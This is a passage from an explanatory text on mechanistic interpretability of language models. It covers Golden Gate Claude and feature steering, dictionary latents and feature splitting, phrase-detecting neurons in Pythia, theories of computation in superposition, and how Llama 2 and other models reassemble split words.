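But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation. Templeton and colleagues typically had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one latent alone, while in ordinary text several related latents are active together. At a hundred times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating a single token forever. Clamping therefore does not show how much the model relies on the direction when it reads an ordinary sentence about the bridge. Ablating the latent would come closer to showing this. Templeton and colleagues ablated latents for other prompts, including one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, but their tests of the bridge latent do not include an ablation.

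A simpler method might also have found a usable direction. For seven other latents that steered well, the researchers took the one or two examples they had used to find each latent, added counterexamples, and computed the difference between the average residual stream on the two groups. Two of the resulting directions steered about as well as the latents. The other five did not work, even after the researchers tuned their strength by hand. The researchers add that with more examples, such methods may equal or surpass dictionary latents. A dictionary's main advantage is that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

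### Golden Gate Claude and its reproductions

In May 2024, the week the paper came out, Anthropic gave the public 24 hours of access to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Sonnet with the bridge latent turned up. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison reports asking for names for a pet pelican. The model first suggested "Golden Gate" and praised the "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

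Anthropic stresses that it neither told the model to play a bridge nor trained it further, and calls the intervention a precise, surgical change to the model's activations. The change was precise in that it followed one direction in the residual stream, but it affected behavior broadly, and the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. The announcement gives examples of these answers but no measurements of how often they occurred or how much the quality of the answers suffered.

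Measurements have to come from open models. One reproduction used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and replaced the Golden Gate Bridge with the Eiffel Tower. The experimenter found a latent for the tower at layer 15 of 32 and added its direction at many strengths. A second language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for mention of the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. Weak steering had no visible effect, while strong steering produced gibberish, in the extreme case the letter E over and over. The useful range between them was narrow, around half the typical length of the activation vector at that layer and about twice the latent's observed maximum.

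At the best steering strength, the model scored 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency across 400 prompts. The same model scored 1.55 for fluency when it was instructed to mention the tower in every answer instead of being steered. The overall score, the harmonic mean of the three ratings, was 0.44 with steering and 1.67 with the instruction. The right strength also depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model claimed to be a large metal structure when asked who it was, but steering had no obvious effect on its answer to a request for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas included the tower, but the answer to the first question became incoherent.

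Clamping the latent, as Anthropic had done, led to more mentions of the tower than adding its direction, and the text was no less fluent. Penalizing repeated words and choosing tokens less randomly made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower latents in four layers at once helped only slightly more. This is weak evidence against the idea that a single latent needs extreme values because the latents that usually activate with it are missing. The eight latents may have been redundant copies of one another, and the search for good strengths was noisy. It is also unclear why Sonnet remained coherent at ten times its latent's maximum activation. For the Eiffel Tower latent, ten times the maximum would be about 48, and settings above 20 almost always produced nonsense. Sonnet may have been more robust because it was larger, or Anthropic may have picked an unusually suitable latent.

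Tests with many concepts gave similar results. In a January 2025 benchmark on two Gemma 2 models, prompting beat every steering method, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the clamping method of Templeton and colleagues, disputes the finding about autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple baselines. Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main experiments with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. They could extract latents and steer with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they had difficulty distinguishing latents with similar themes.

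A latent's effect can even change in kind as its strength changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, whose strongest examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. As the researchers strengthened the latent, disclaimers became rarer and finally vanished. At a medium setting the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, in a minority of cases fully coherently, so the label fitted only part of the latent's range. They also found that common checks for loops and abnormal length detected no breakdown in some experiments where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. Studies that rely on such checks may therefore understate how much steering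 degrades the output.

Nobody has published a comparable sweep for the bridge latent in Sonnet. Its top examples are consistent with its effect at ten times its maximum activation, which isn't true of the Qwen latent, but this evidence covers only two points in a wide range of activations.

### Neighbors, splitting and missing concepts

Templeton and colleagues compared the directions in the dictionaries by the cosine of the angle between them. The latents close to the bridge's represent other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Those somewhat further away represent Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, and those further still represent tourist destinations in other parts of the world, including the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye. The nearest neighbors fit a pattern that Prieto and colleagues had found in much smaller networks, where words that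 occur together get overlapping directions. The Isle of Skye probably appears in few texts with the bridge, so directions also seem to overlap when places are of a similar kind.

Because of these overlaps, clamping is less selective than it looks from the formula. Suppose the directions for the bridge and Alcatraz, both of length 1, had a cosine of 0.3 (an invented figure). Raising the bridge latent from zero to ten times its maximum would then also move the stream along the Alcatraz direction by three times the bridge latent's maximum. Some of what Golden Gate Claude wrote may have come from movement along neighboring directions like this one.

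Larger dictionaries can split a concept into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The 1M dictionary has a single latent for San Francisco, while the 4M dictionary has two with more specific meanings and the 34M dictionary has eleven. Larger dictionaries also add new concepts. For instance, the two larger dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes near the San Francisco latents, with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary.

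Feature splitting makes it hard to say that a concept has a single direction. A researcher who had only the 1M dictionary might conclude that Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco, while the 34M dictionary has eleven. The bridge latent comes from the 34M dictionary, the largest of those trained, and an even larger one might divide it too, perhaps into the bridge as a sight and the bridge as a road. The tests show that this latent's direction tracks the bridge closely when strongly active, but not that it is the smallest unit in which the model handles the bridge.

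Whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept depends mostly on how often the concept occurs. The researchers looked for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. A dictionary had a 50% chance of having a latent for a concept whose name made up slightly less than one token in N, where N is the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

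Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in the 34M dictionary. The model may represent the rest with directions that the autoencoder did not find, or by combining several broader features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would identify New York City. A famous landmark like the Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned often enough to clear the threshold for having its own latent, so finding that latent is weak evidence that less famous places have them too.

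### From earlier neurons to the middle layer

Templeton and colleagues checked whether latents merely copied single neurons in earlier MLP layers, which would make the dictionary superfluous. They compared the activations of a random sample of latents from the 1M dictionary with those of every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82 percent of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They inspected some of these pairs and found that the latent and neuron had almost nothing in common. Randomly chosen latents were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

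Critics pointed out that 0.3 is not a small correlation in this setting, because unrelated signals measured over many tokens would have a correlation much closer to zero. The two observations are compatible, since a latent that was the sum of eleven independent, equally varying neurons would have a correlation of 0.30 with each. One would expect this kind of result if features share neurons. However, the sample came from the smallest dictionary, and the researchers do not report which neurons contribute to the bridge latent.

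The study examines only the middle layer, so it does not measure the bridge direction in earlier or later layers. Because the residual stream is a running sum, an autoencoder can find a feature that several earlier layers contribute to, but it cannot identify those layers from the sum. It also misses any part of the feature that the model adds after the middle layer. The bridge experiments do not examine attention heads, so they cannot show whether heads carried "Golden" and "Gate" to the position of "Bridge".

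The model may not even have combined the parts by the middle layer. The encoder has an offset and a ReLU, like the made-up neuron that fired only when it received both "Golden Gate" and "bridge". If the stream held these two parts separately, the encoder could combine them itself and produce a latent that responds only to the pair. Clamping would not reveal this, because adding both parts to the stream might also make the model write about the bridge. The sentences in other languages are only partial evidence against this explanation, since the Chinese name, for example, also consists of words for gold, gate and bridge. The pictures are stronger evidence against it. To find out where the parts are combined, researchers have to examine the neurons and attention heads that write to the stream in earlier layers.

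## Neurons for two-word phrases in Pythia

If MLP layers combine the words of a name, some of their neurons should respond to a phrase but not to its separate words.

Such a response has to be nonlinear. Let g be 1 if the stream at "Bridge" carries "Golden Gate" and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be 1 if the current word is "bridge". A linear function that is 0 when neither is present and 0 for each of them alone is also 0 for the pair. A neuron that computes

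ReLU(g + b − 1)

gives 1 for the pair and 0 in the other three cases, which makes it a logical AND.

Because feature directions overlap, a real neuron doesn't receive exact zeros and ones. Suppose that in a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge, other active features raise the reading of g from 0 to 0.3. The neuron then outputs 0.3 + 1 − 1 = 0.3, a false signal for the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.3 removes the false signal but, like the bias in the pentagon, also weakens the true one, here from 1 to 0.7.

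### Searching for phrase neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for neurons for two-word phrases in seven models from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open language models. The smallest has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 MLP neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 MLP neurons.

Their method, sparse probing, restricts a probe to at most k neurons of one layer. The researchers compare each neuron's average activation on texts with and without a feature, keep the neurons that differ most, narrow these to k, and fit a linear classifier to those. The limit matters because a probe with access to thousands of neurons might combine the two words itself, even if no neuron in the model does.

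Gurnee and colleagues started with the thousand most frequent word pairs in a large collection of text and dropped those in which one word strongly predicts the other. From the remaining pairs they picked 21 whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "credit card". For each phrase they gathered up to 2,000 short passages that end in it, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different word. These comparisons rule out neurons that respond to "security" whatever word comes before it.

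The first MLP layer in Pythia can't pass it either. Attention and MLP layers in these models read the residual stream in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives information about only the current token. In the layers just after it, the researchers found many individual neurons that separated the passages almost perfectly.

On ordinary text, the same neurons looked much less selective. Neuron 111 in the second layer of the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and many other unrelated word sequences. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would mistake it for a neuron that responds to German.

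Adding up the activations of several neurons removes much of the ambiguity. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues picked three neurons in the same layer. Each responded to the phrase but mostly not to either word in other combinations. Each also responded to unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than to the phrase. Because this unrelated text was different for each neuron, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the sample.

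Small groups also beat single neurons on other kinds of features, though by less. The study covered more than 100 features, from programming languages to people's occupations. It scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. A perfect probe scores 1. Averaged over all features and models, probes using the best single neuron scored about 0.83, and those using the best eight scored about 0.90. Probes using eight neurons picked at random scored 0.76, so a fairly high score is less impressive than it sounds.

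### Whether the phrases are in superposition

Neurons with several meanings could also arise from perpendicular features that are rotated relative to the neurons, so they don't establish superposition. To test this alternative, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The individual neurons predicted the phrases better. Phrase detectors therefore seem to line up with neurons to some degree, which they would not do after a random rotation.

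The case for superposition also requires that a layer detect more features than it has neurons. The researchers argue for this from how much models know. GPT-3, for instance, probably recognizes more people's names than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). The claim is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it, because it covered only 21 phrases and each MLP layer in the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons.

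They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Two-word phrases suit superposition unusually well because only one can end at any position, so two are never active there at once. Two dimensions can then hold any number of phrases, spaced evenly around a circle, if the vectors are long enough and the biases negative enough to suppress neighboring phrases. A hundred phrases would need a length of 22.5 and a bias of −506, compared with 1.20 and −0.447 for the five features of the pentagon.

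Pythia's early layers do combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, most clearly in the first quarter of the network. This evidence is only suggestive, because the calculation gives every feature its own neuron for the readout and so describes how features crowd the residual stream rather than how they share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern.

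Later work has supported some parts of this early study more than others. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet showed that features rarely match single neurons in that much larger model too. There is less support for the picture of neurons as switches, since a later study of Llama 2 7B found that an MLP layer acts smoothly and not as a gate. Pythia's neurons also use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

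### Twelve phrases from nine neurons

A language model has to store many features in a narrow residual stream and also compute new ones with too few neurons. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more features than it has neurons. It uses several neurons for each feature and each neuron for several features.

A small constructed example shows how this can work. Nine neurons are arranged in a grid, with 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 7, 8, 9 at the bottom. Each phrase is assigned its own set of three neurons that form a line, either a row, a column, or a diagonal that wraps around the edge of the grid. There are twelve such lines, so the nine neurons can handle twelve phrases. Each neuron lies on four lines, and no two lines share more than one neuron.

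Each neuron adds 1 if the previous word is the first word of any of its four phrases, adds another 1 if the current word is the second word of any of them, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Its output is therefore the same for all four phrases, and it also fires for "social factors" if its phrases include "social security" and "prime factors". Suppose "social security" uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, "prime factors" uses 1, 4 and 7, and "credit card" uses 4, 5 and 6. The table adds up the activations for the first two phrases.

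| Input | Neurons that fire | Total for "social security" | Total for "prime factors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| "prime factors" | 1, 4, 7 | 1 | 3 |
| "credit card" | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 1 |
| "social factors" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "social card" | none | 0 | 0 |

A phrase scores 3 when it occurs and at most 1 for any other combination of these words, so a threshold of 2 identifies it. The margin shrinks if phrases share words. For example, if "social media" were also among the twelve, some wrong combinations would reach 2.

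Nine neurons save only three compared with one neuron per phrase, but larger groups save far more. In an 11 by 11 grid, quadratic curves that wrap around the edges can replace the lines. The 121 neurons then handle 1,331 phrases. Each phrase uses eleven neurons and shares at most two of them with any other phrase. If no two phrases have a word in common, the right phrase scores 11 and any wrong combination scores at most 2. Larger groups also average out random errors. If the errors of eleven neurons are independent, adding the neurons' outputs multiplies the signal by 11 but the typical error by only about 3.3.

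### How many ANDs a layer can compute

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how far neurons can be shared in this way. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of m features, each either present or absent, when only a small fixed number are present at once. Using one neuron per pair would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that read both features in a pair gives an estimate of that pair's AND. Other features can make some of these neurons fire when the two features aren't both present, but with enough neurons the average stays within a chosen error ε.

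The number of neurons this takes grows only as (log m)⁸/ε², far more slowly than the number of pairs. The result matters mainly for this growth rate. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ alone is about 25 billion. That is a twentieth of the 500 billion pairs, but far more neurons than any layer has.

This first result assumes that each input feature arrives separately. In a language model, the inputs overlap in the residual stream, so the layer also has to separate them, which introduces errors into the calculation. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough in this case.

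Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, instead require a network that can compute any list of pairs, with each answer in its assigned place, when only the parameters may change from one list to the next. The parameters must therefore contain enough information to specify the list. A given set of 1,000 pairs can be ordered in 1,000! ways, and specifying one order takes about 8,530 bits. A network consisting of one square matrix with a single bit per entry would need at least 93 neurons to hold that much information.

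More generally, m′ ANDs require on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers and n neurons per layer has roughly n² parameters, so n must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches this limit, with a width proportional to √m′ · log m′ when at most a fixed number of inputs are active.

This explains why computing features takes more width than storing them. A layer can store a feature if its direction is distinct enough from the others, but to compute the feature, the weights must also determine which inputs produce it. With n neurons, a network that can handle any list computes at most on the order of n²/log n features. Doubling the width raises this limit slightly less than fourfold, whereas it squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions that are certain to fit.

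This limit doesn't apply to the construction by Hänni and colleagues, which handles the roughly m²/2 pairs of m features with a width of √m, far below the square root of the number of pairs. Their network always computes every pair, so its parameters don't need to specify which ones. Language models arguably face a task closer to Adler and Shavit's, because they have to learn that "social security" is a phrase and "social factors" is not, and to attach different facts to each phrase. Still, the limit is for an architecture that can realize every possible list, and a single network trained on one list could be narrower.

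Small errors can also add up over many layers. Adler and Shavit's network avoids this by recovering each answer exactly before passing it on. Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up approximate answers. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether trained models do anything similar. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments as evidence that large language models correct errors in specific features.

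### The dispute over compressed computation

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a toy network that seemed to show training could. It had 50 ReLU neurons and received 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and had to output the ReLU of every input. The simplest solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50, for an average loss of 0.083, half the loss from ignoring every input. The trained network did better, apparently because the inputs shared neurons.

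Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The network wrote its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection then passed them straight to the output, where each reading picked up a little of the other inputs. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this leakage, which is a linear task and has nothing to do with computing 100 ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues show that the neurons' task is equivalent to producing

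y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the correction for the leakage. When they set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat the simplest solution on sparse inputs. A network that had first trained with the leakage lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these results come from single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how the original network reached its loss. But the control is direct, and it removes the reason for thinking that the network computed in superposition.

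Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both the original paper and the critique, then co-wrote a third study with a different outcome. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so the usual loss favors ignoring one feature. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the new loss favors getting both partly right.

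Their network learned only half of the 100 features when trained with squared error. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well, and the simplest solution's loss was 28 times the network's. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried also spread the error evenly across the features.

The weights show that each feature strongly activates 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and that each neuron responds strongly to 10 to 12 features, much like the phrases in the grid. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, the researchers placed the activations that one feature produces on the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the second feature. The network also makes the same trade-off as the raised threshold in the bridge example. It keeps false signals small, but its outputs are too weak, at roughly 81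 percent of the correct strength according to Shi and colleagues.

### What training finds

Networks don't always need a fourth-power loss to learn to share neurons between features. Elhage and colleagues had already trained a small network to output the absolute values of sparse features, and its features shared neurons under an ordinary squared error. Shi and colleagues describe another study in which networks trained on ANDs developed routes like those in one of Adler and Shavit's constructions. Training doesn't always produce a sparse code. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy network trained on the all-pairs task, whereas the construction by Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to only a small share of the inputs. The outcome evidently depends on the task, the architecture and the loss. None of these networks predicts text, so we can't tell from them which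 solution a language model's training favors.

Being able to read a phrase from a layer's activations may reveal little about what the model has learned. Hänni and colleagues prove that the AND of any two features can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights, using the right weighted sum of its neurons. A probe that draws on a whole layer could therefore detect "social security" in a network that has learned nothing about it. The detectors in Pythia are harder to explain this way because they consist of one neuron or a few, but Gurnee and colleagues based their case on activations and weights and did not ablate the neurons. Ablating one neuron might change little if others in its group compensate. Ablating the whole group would be a stronger test, but it would also disturb every other phrase that uses those neurons.

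## Split words reassembled in Llama 2 7B

Gurnee and colleagues inferred what Pythia's MLP layers do from activations and weights. To test their inference by intervention, researchers need to know what a correctly assembled representation looks like, and nobody knows that for a phrase such as "social security". Single words avoid this problem. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has separate tokens for "poor", "po" and "or", so researchers can feed it "po" and "or" and check whether it forms the same representation as it does for "poor".

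Tokenizers split rare words and many names into pieces, so models constantly have to reconstruct whole words and names internally from their tokens. This process is called detokenization. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) deliberately split words to test directly whether attention moves the information between tokens and MLP layers combine it.

### Measuring whether a word came back together

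Busigin and Pinter collected 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B stores as single tokens. They ran each one whole and in two pieces, with no surrounding text. The model has 32 layers, which they count from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer and layer 30 the last but one. They call their measure of success canonicity:

canonicity = cos(s₃₀, w₃₀)

Here s₃₀ is the residual stream after layer 30 at the second piece, and w₃₀ is the stream at the same depth for the whole word. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers left out the final layer because it reshapes the stream to predict the next token.

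Splits with high canonicity changed the model's predictions less often than splits with low canonicity. Among the 20 percent of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's first choice for the next token matched its choice after the whole word in 78 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent among the lowest 20 percent. For example, after "ad|vanced" the model continues much as it does after the whole word, with words such as "technology". After "advance|d" it predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

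Busigin and Pinter's measure compares a split word's representation with the model's own representation of the whole word. They acknowledge that a split word could end up elsewhere in activation space and still work well, though their measure would count it as a partial failure.

### Pairs that share one piece

The experiment uses pairs of split words that share one piece, where the model reassembles one word well and the other badly. In some pairs the first piece differs, as in "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48). In other pairs the second piece differs, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51).

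"Poor" and "error" start from the same embedding at the position of "or". Anything that distinguishes them there must come from the previous position, and only attention heads can carry it over. With "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the heads have the same first piece to copy from, so the difference in outcome should come from how the model processes "lder" and "od".

An attention head might weight a shared first piece such as "fo" differently in each word, because it computes its query from the second piece. Busigin and Pinter therefore compared the outputs of the layer 1 attention directly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.95 within these pairs, compared with 0.74 for words with different first pieces.

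The researchers kept only pairs whose canonicity differed by at least 0.30, which left 6,409 pairs with different first pieces and 6,254 with different second pieces. They then patched activations from the successful run into the failed one. For instance, they ran "err|or", replaced one component's output at "or" with its output from the "po|or" run, and measured how close the result came to "poor". They report the share of the gap that each patch closes:

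gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Each of the three terms is a cosine similarity to the whole word from the successful run, in this case "poor". On average, the failed run starts at 0.43 and the successful run reaches 0.95.

### What the attention heads bring

When the first pieces differed, replacing the attention output of layer 1 closed 53 percent of the gap, a rise from 0.43 to about 0.71. No other single component had as large an effect. Patches in layer 0 had no effect because no information from the first piece had yet reached the second. When the pairs shared their first piece, the layer 1 attention patch closed only 1 percent of the gap.

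The patch also changed the model's predictions. The failed run's top next-token prediction matched the one after the other word in 3.5 percent of cases before the patch and 27.6 percent after it. Successful splits matched in 60.4 percent of cases. With a patch from an unrelated word, the match rate was 3.9 percent, so the effect depends on which word the activation comes from.

Heads 24, 27 and 28 carry most of this signal. Replacing their outputs together closed 39 percent of the gap. Head 27 alone closed 17 percent and the other two together closed 7 percent, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones. Almost all of the difference between the runs comes from the value vectors at the first piece, which hold the content that the heads copy, and very little comes from the heads' attention weights.

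That content bears little resemblance to the finished word. The three heads' output vectors have an average cosine of 0.053 with the whole word's embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.053 is above chance, but only about 0.3 percent of such a vector's squared length lies along the word's direction. Attention evidently delivers something specific to "po", and later components make "poor" out of it.

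Heads in early layers copy from the previous token in any text, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch with ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". These pairs have no single-token equivalent to use as a reference, so they measured similarity to the successful run's residual stream at layer 30 instead. The patch closed 50.8 percent of the gap for split words, about eight times the 6.2 percent it closed for ordinary pairs. This comparison does not show how strong the effect is for two words that form a name.

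Two other studies support the role of early attention. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) measured attention weights in the same model for 5,571 words that the tokenizer splits in two. In layers 1 and 2, the second piece attended to the first more strongly than an ordinary one-token word attended to the token before it. In layers 3 to 17, it attended less strongly than the one-token word did. These are only correlations, but they point to the same layers as the patches.

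In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave other models exam questions spelled out letter by letter, without spaces, and looked for the original tokens in the models' hidden states. At the best layer, they could recover between 51 and 97 percent of the tokens, depending on the model and the set of questions. When they stopped the letters of a token from attending to one another in early layers, both recovery and accuracy fell substantially. But the recovery rate is a poor predictor of how much accuracy different models lose when questions are spelled out. On one set of easy science questions, 54 percent of the tokens were recoverable from Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while 70 percent were recoverable from Llama 3.2 3B, which lost 35.8.

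### What the MLP layer contributes

For pairs such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", replacing the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53 percent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits the first piece and the MLP layer combines it with the second.

This patch is harder to interpret than the attention patch because the MLP output at "lder" depends both on what attention brought from "fo" and on "lder" itself. Copying it into the "fo|od" run gives later layers the information that the second piece was "lder", even if the MLP layer didn't combine the two pieces. As a control, the researchers copied the output from an unrelated word, which closed 12 percent of the gap. But that word shares neither piece with the target. A better control would copy the MLP output from a word like "ho|lder", which shares only the second.

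Pairs that differ only in the first piece avoid this problem, since the second piece is the same in both runs. For these pairs, the most effective MLP patch was at layer 2 and closed 28 percent of the gap. The MLP output must therefore contain information about the first piece, although the layer could just be passing on what attention had already written to the residual stream.

Setting the layer 1 MLP output to zero at the second piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP layer. After layer 3, ablating any one MLP layer left canonicity above 0.93. Ablating the layer 0 MLP lowered canonicity by about as much as ablating layer 1, even though the researchers say nothing from the first piece has reached the second by then. A drop this large can evidently occur without disrupting how the pieces are combined, perhaps because the early MLP layers also do necessary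 work on the second piece alone.

The evidence that attention moves the pieces of a split word is therefore stronger than the evidence that the MLP layer combines them. Some component has to combine them, and the MLP layer remains the obvious candidate.

All these interventions used words without context. To test whether the results carry over to normal text, Busigin and Pinter computed a direction that separates successful from failed splits in the stream after layer 2, by subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other. They then scored held-out words in Wikipedia sentences by their position along this direction. A randomly chosen successful split scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one 91 percent of the time. They left out the middle 60 percent of splits, which makes the task easier, but the early traces of success and failure do look similar with and without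 context.

### Relays in longer words

Busigin and Pinter also split words into up to six pieces. For each number of pieces, they patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where the patch closed 80 percent of the gap. This was layer 2 for two-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

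The layer at which a split word is reassembled also depends on the position of the piece that distinguishes it from other words. Three-piece words that differed only in the middle piece reached 80 percent at layer 3, while those that differed in the first piece did not reach it until layer 5. If attention heads always copied directly from the first piece to the last, the extra distance would not require more layers.

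To test whether the middle pieces pass the signal along, the researchers used pairs such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", which differ only in the first piece. In the successful run, they replaced the residual streams at the middle pieces with those from the failed run. The middle pieces are the same in both words, so any harm at the last piece must come from losing information about the first piece that the middle positions had picked up. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each successive position.

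Replacing all the middle positions at once, at layer 2, lowered canonicity by 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. In five-piece words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position alone, so the relays are partly redundant. The moderate drops suggest that much of the signal takes a direct route or passes through the relays at another layer. But canonicity stays well above zero even for a split that fails badly, so 21 percent is a larger share of the possible loss than it appears.

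The equations allow two routes for "Golden Gate Bridge", one direct and one through "Gate", and both therefore seem to have counterparts in split words.

### Twelve models and their position encodings

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on eleven more models with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In each, the last position first collected information from the earlier one, and MLP outputs specific to the word appeared at the same depth or slightly later. Some delay is unavoidable in Pythia because its attention and MLP layers work in parallel.

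The models differed in how many layers they needed, and the difference followed the way they encode position. GPT-2 and some other models learn a separate vector for each place in the input and add it to the token's embedding. This is a learned absolute encoding. A head then has to work out from the vectors for positions 56 and 57 that the two are neighbors. Llama 2 and most newer models use a rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. If Rᵢ is the rotation at position i, the score for a query q at position i and a key k at position j is

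(Rᵢq) · (Rⱼk) = q · (Rⱼ₋ᵢk)

and depends on position only through the distance j − i. A head can therefore look for "the token just before this one" directly. A third method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to distance.

The table gives the first layer at which patching the stream at the last piece closed 80 percent of the gap.

| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
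|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The groups don't differ consistently in width, depth or training data. They differ almost consistently in tokenizer, since all five models with learned encodings use GPT-2's tokenizer and GPT-J is the only rotary model that does. GPT-J reassembled two-piece words faster than any other model, which is evidence against the tokenizer as the cause, but GPT-J is only one model. Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention heads in the slower models must first recover relative positions from absolute ones, but they haven't tested this.

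An earlier analysis of GPT-2's smallest version, with 124 million parameters, makes the explanation less straightforward. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied its first attention layer without running the model on any text. In that layer, the vector at each position is just a token embedding e plus a position vector p. Apart from a scaling factor, the score with which a head at position i attends to position j is

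(eᵢ + pᵢ) M (eⱼ + pⱼ) + b · (eⱼ + pⱼ)

where the matrix M and the vector b come from the head's weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One depends only on the two tokens, and others only on the two positions.

The token term shows which tokens a head links. In head 7, the two highest scores for "iens", out of 50,257 tokens, are for "sap" and "Al", forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". The highest scores for "Jackson" are for "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Of the twelve heads, head 7 was also best at ranking the tokens that often precede a given token in web text. The position terms favor nearby tokens, and head 7's attention weights on real text followed the pattern the researchers had calculated from these terms.

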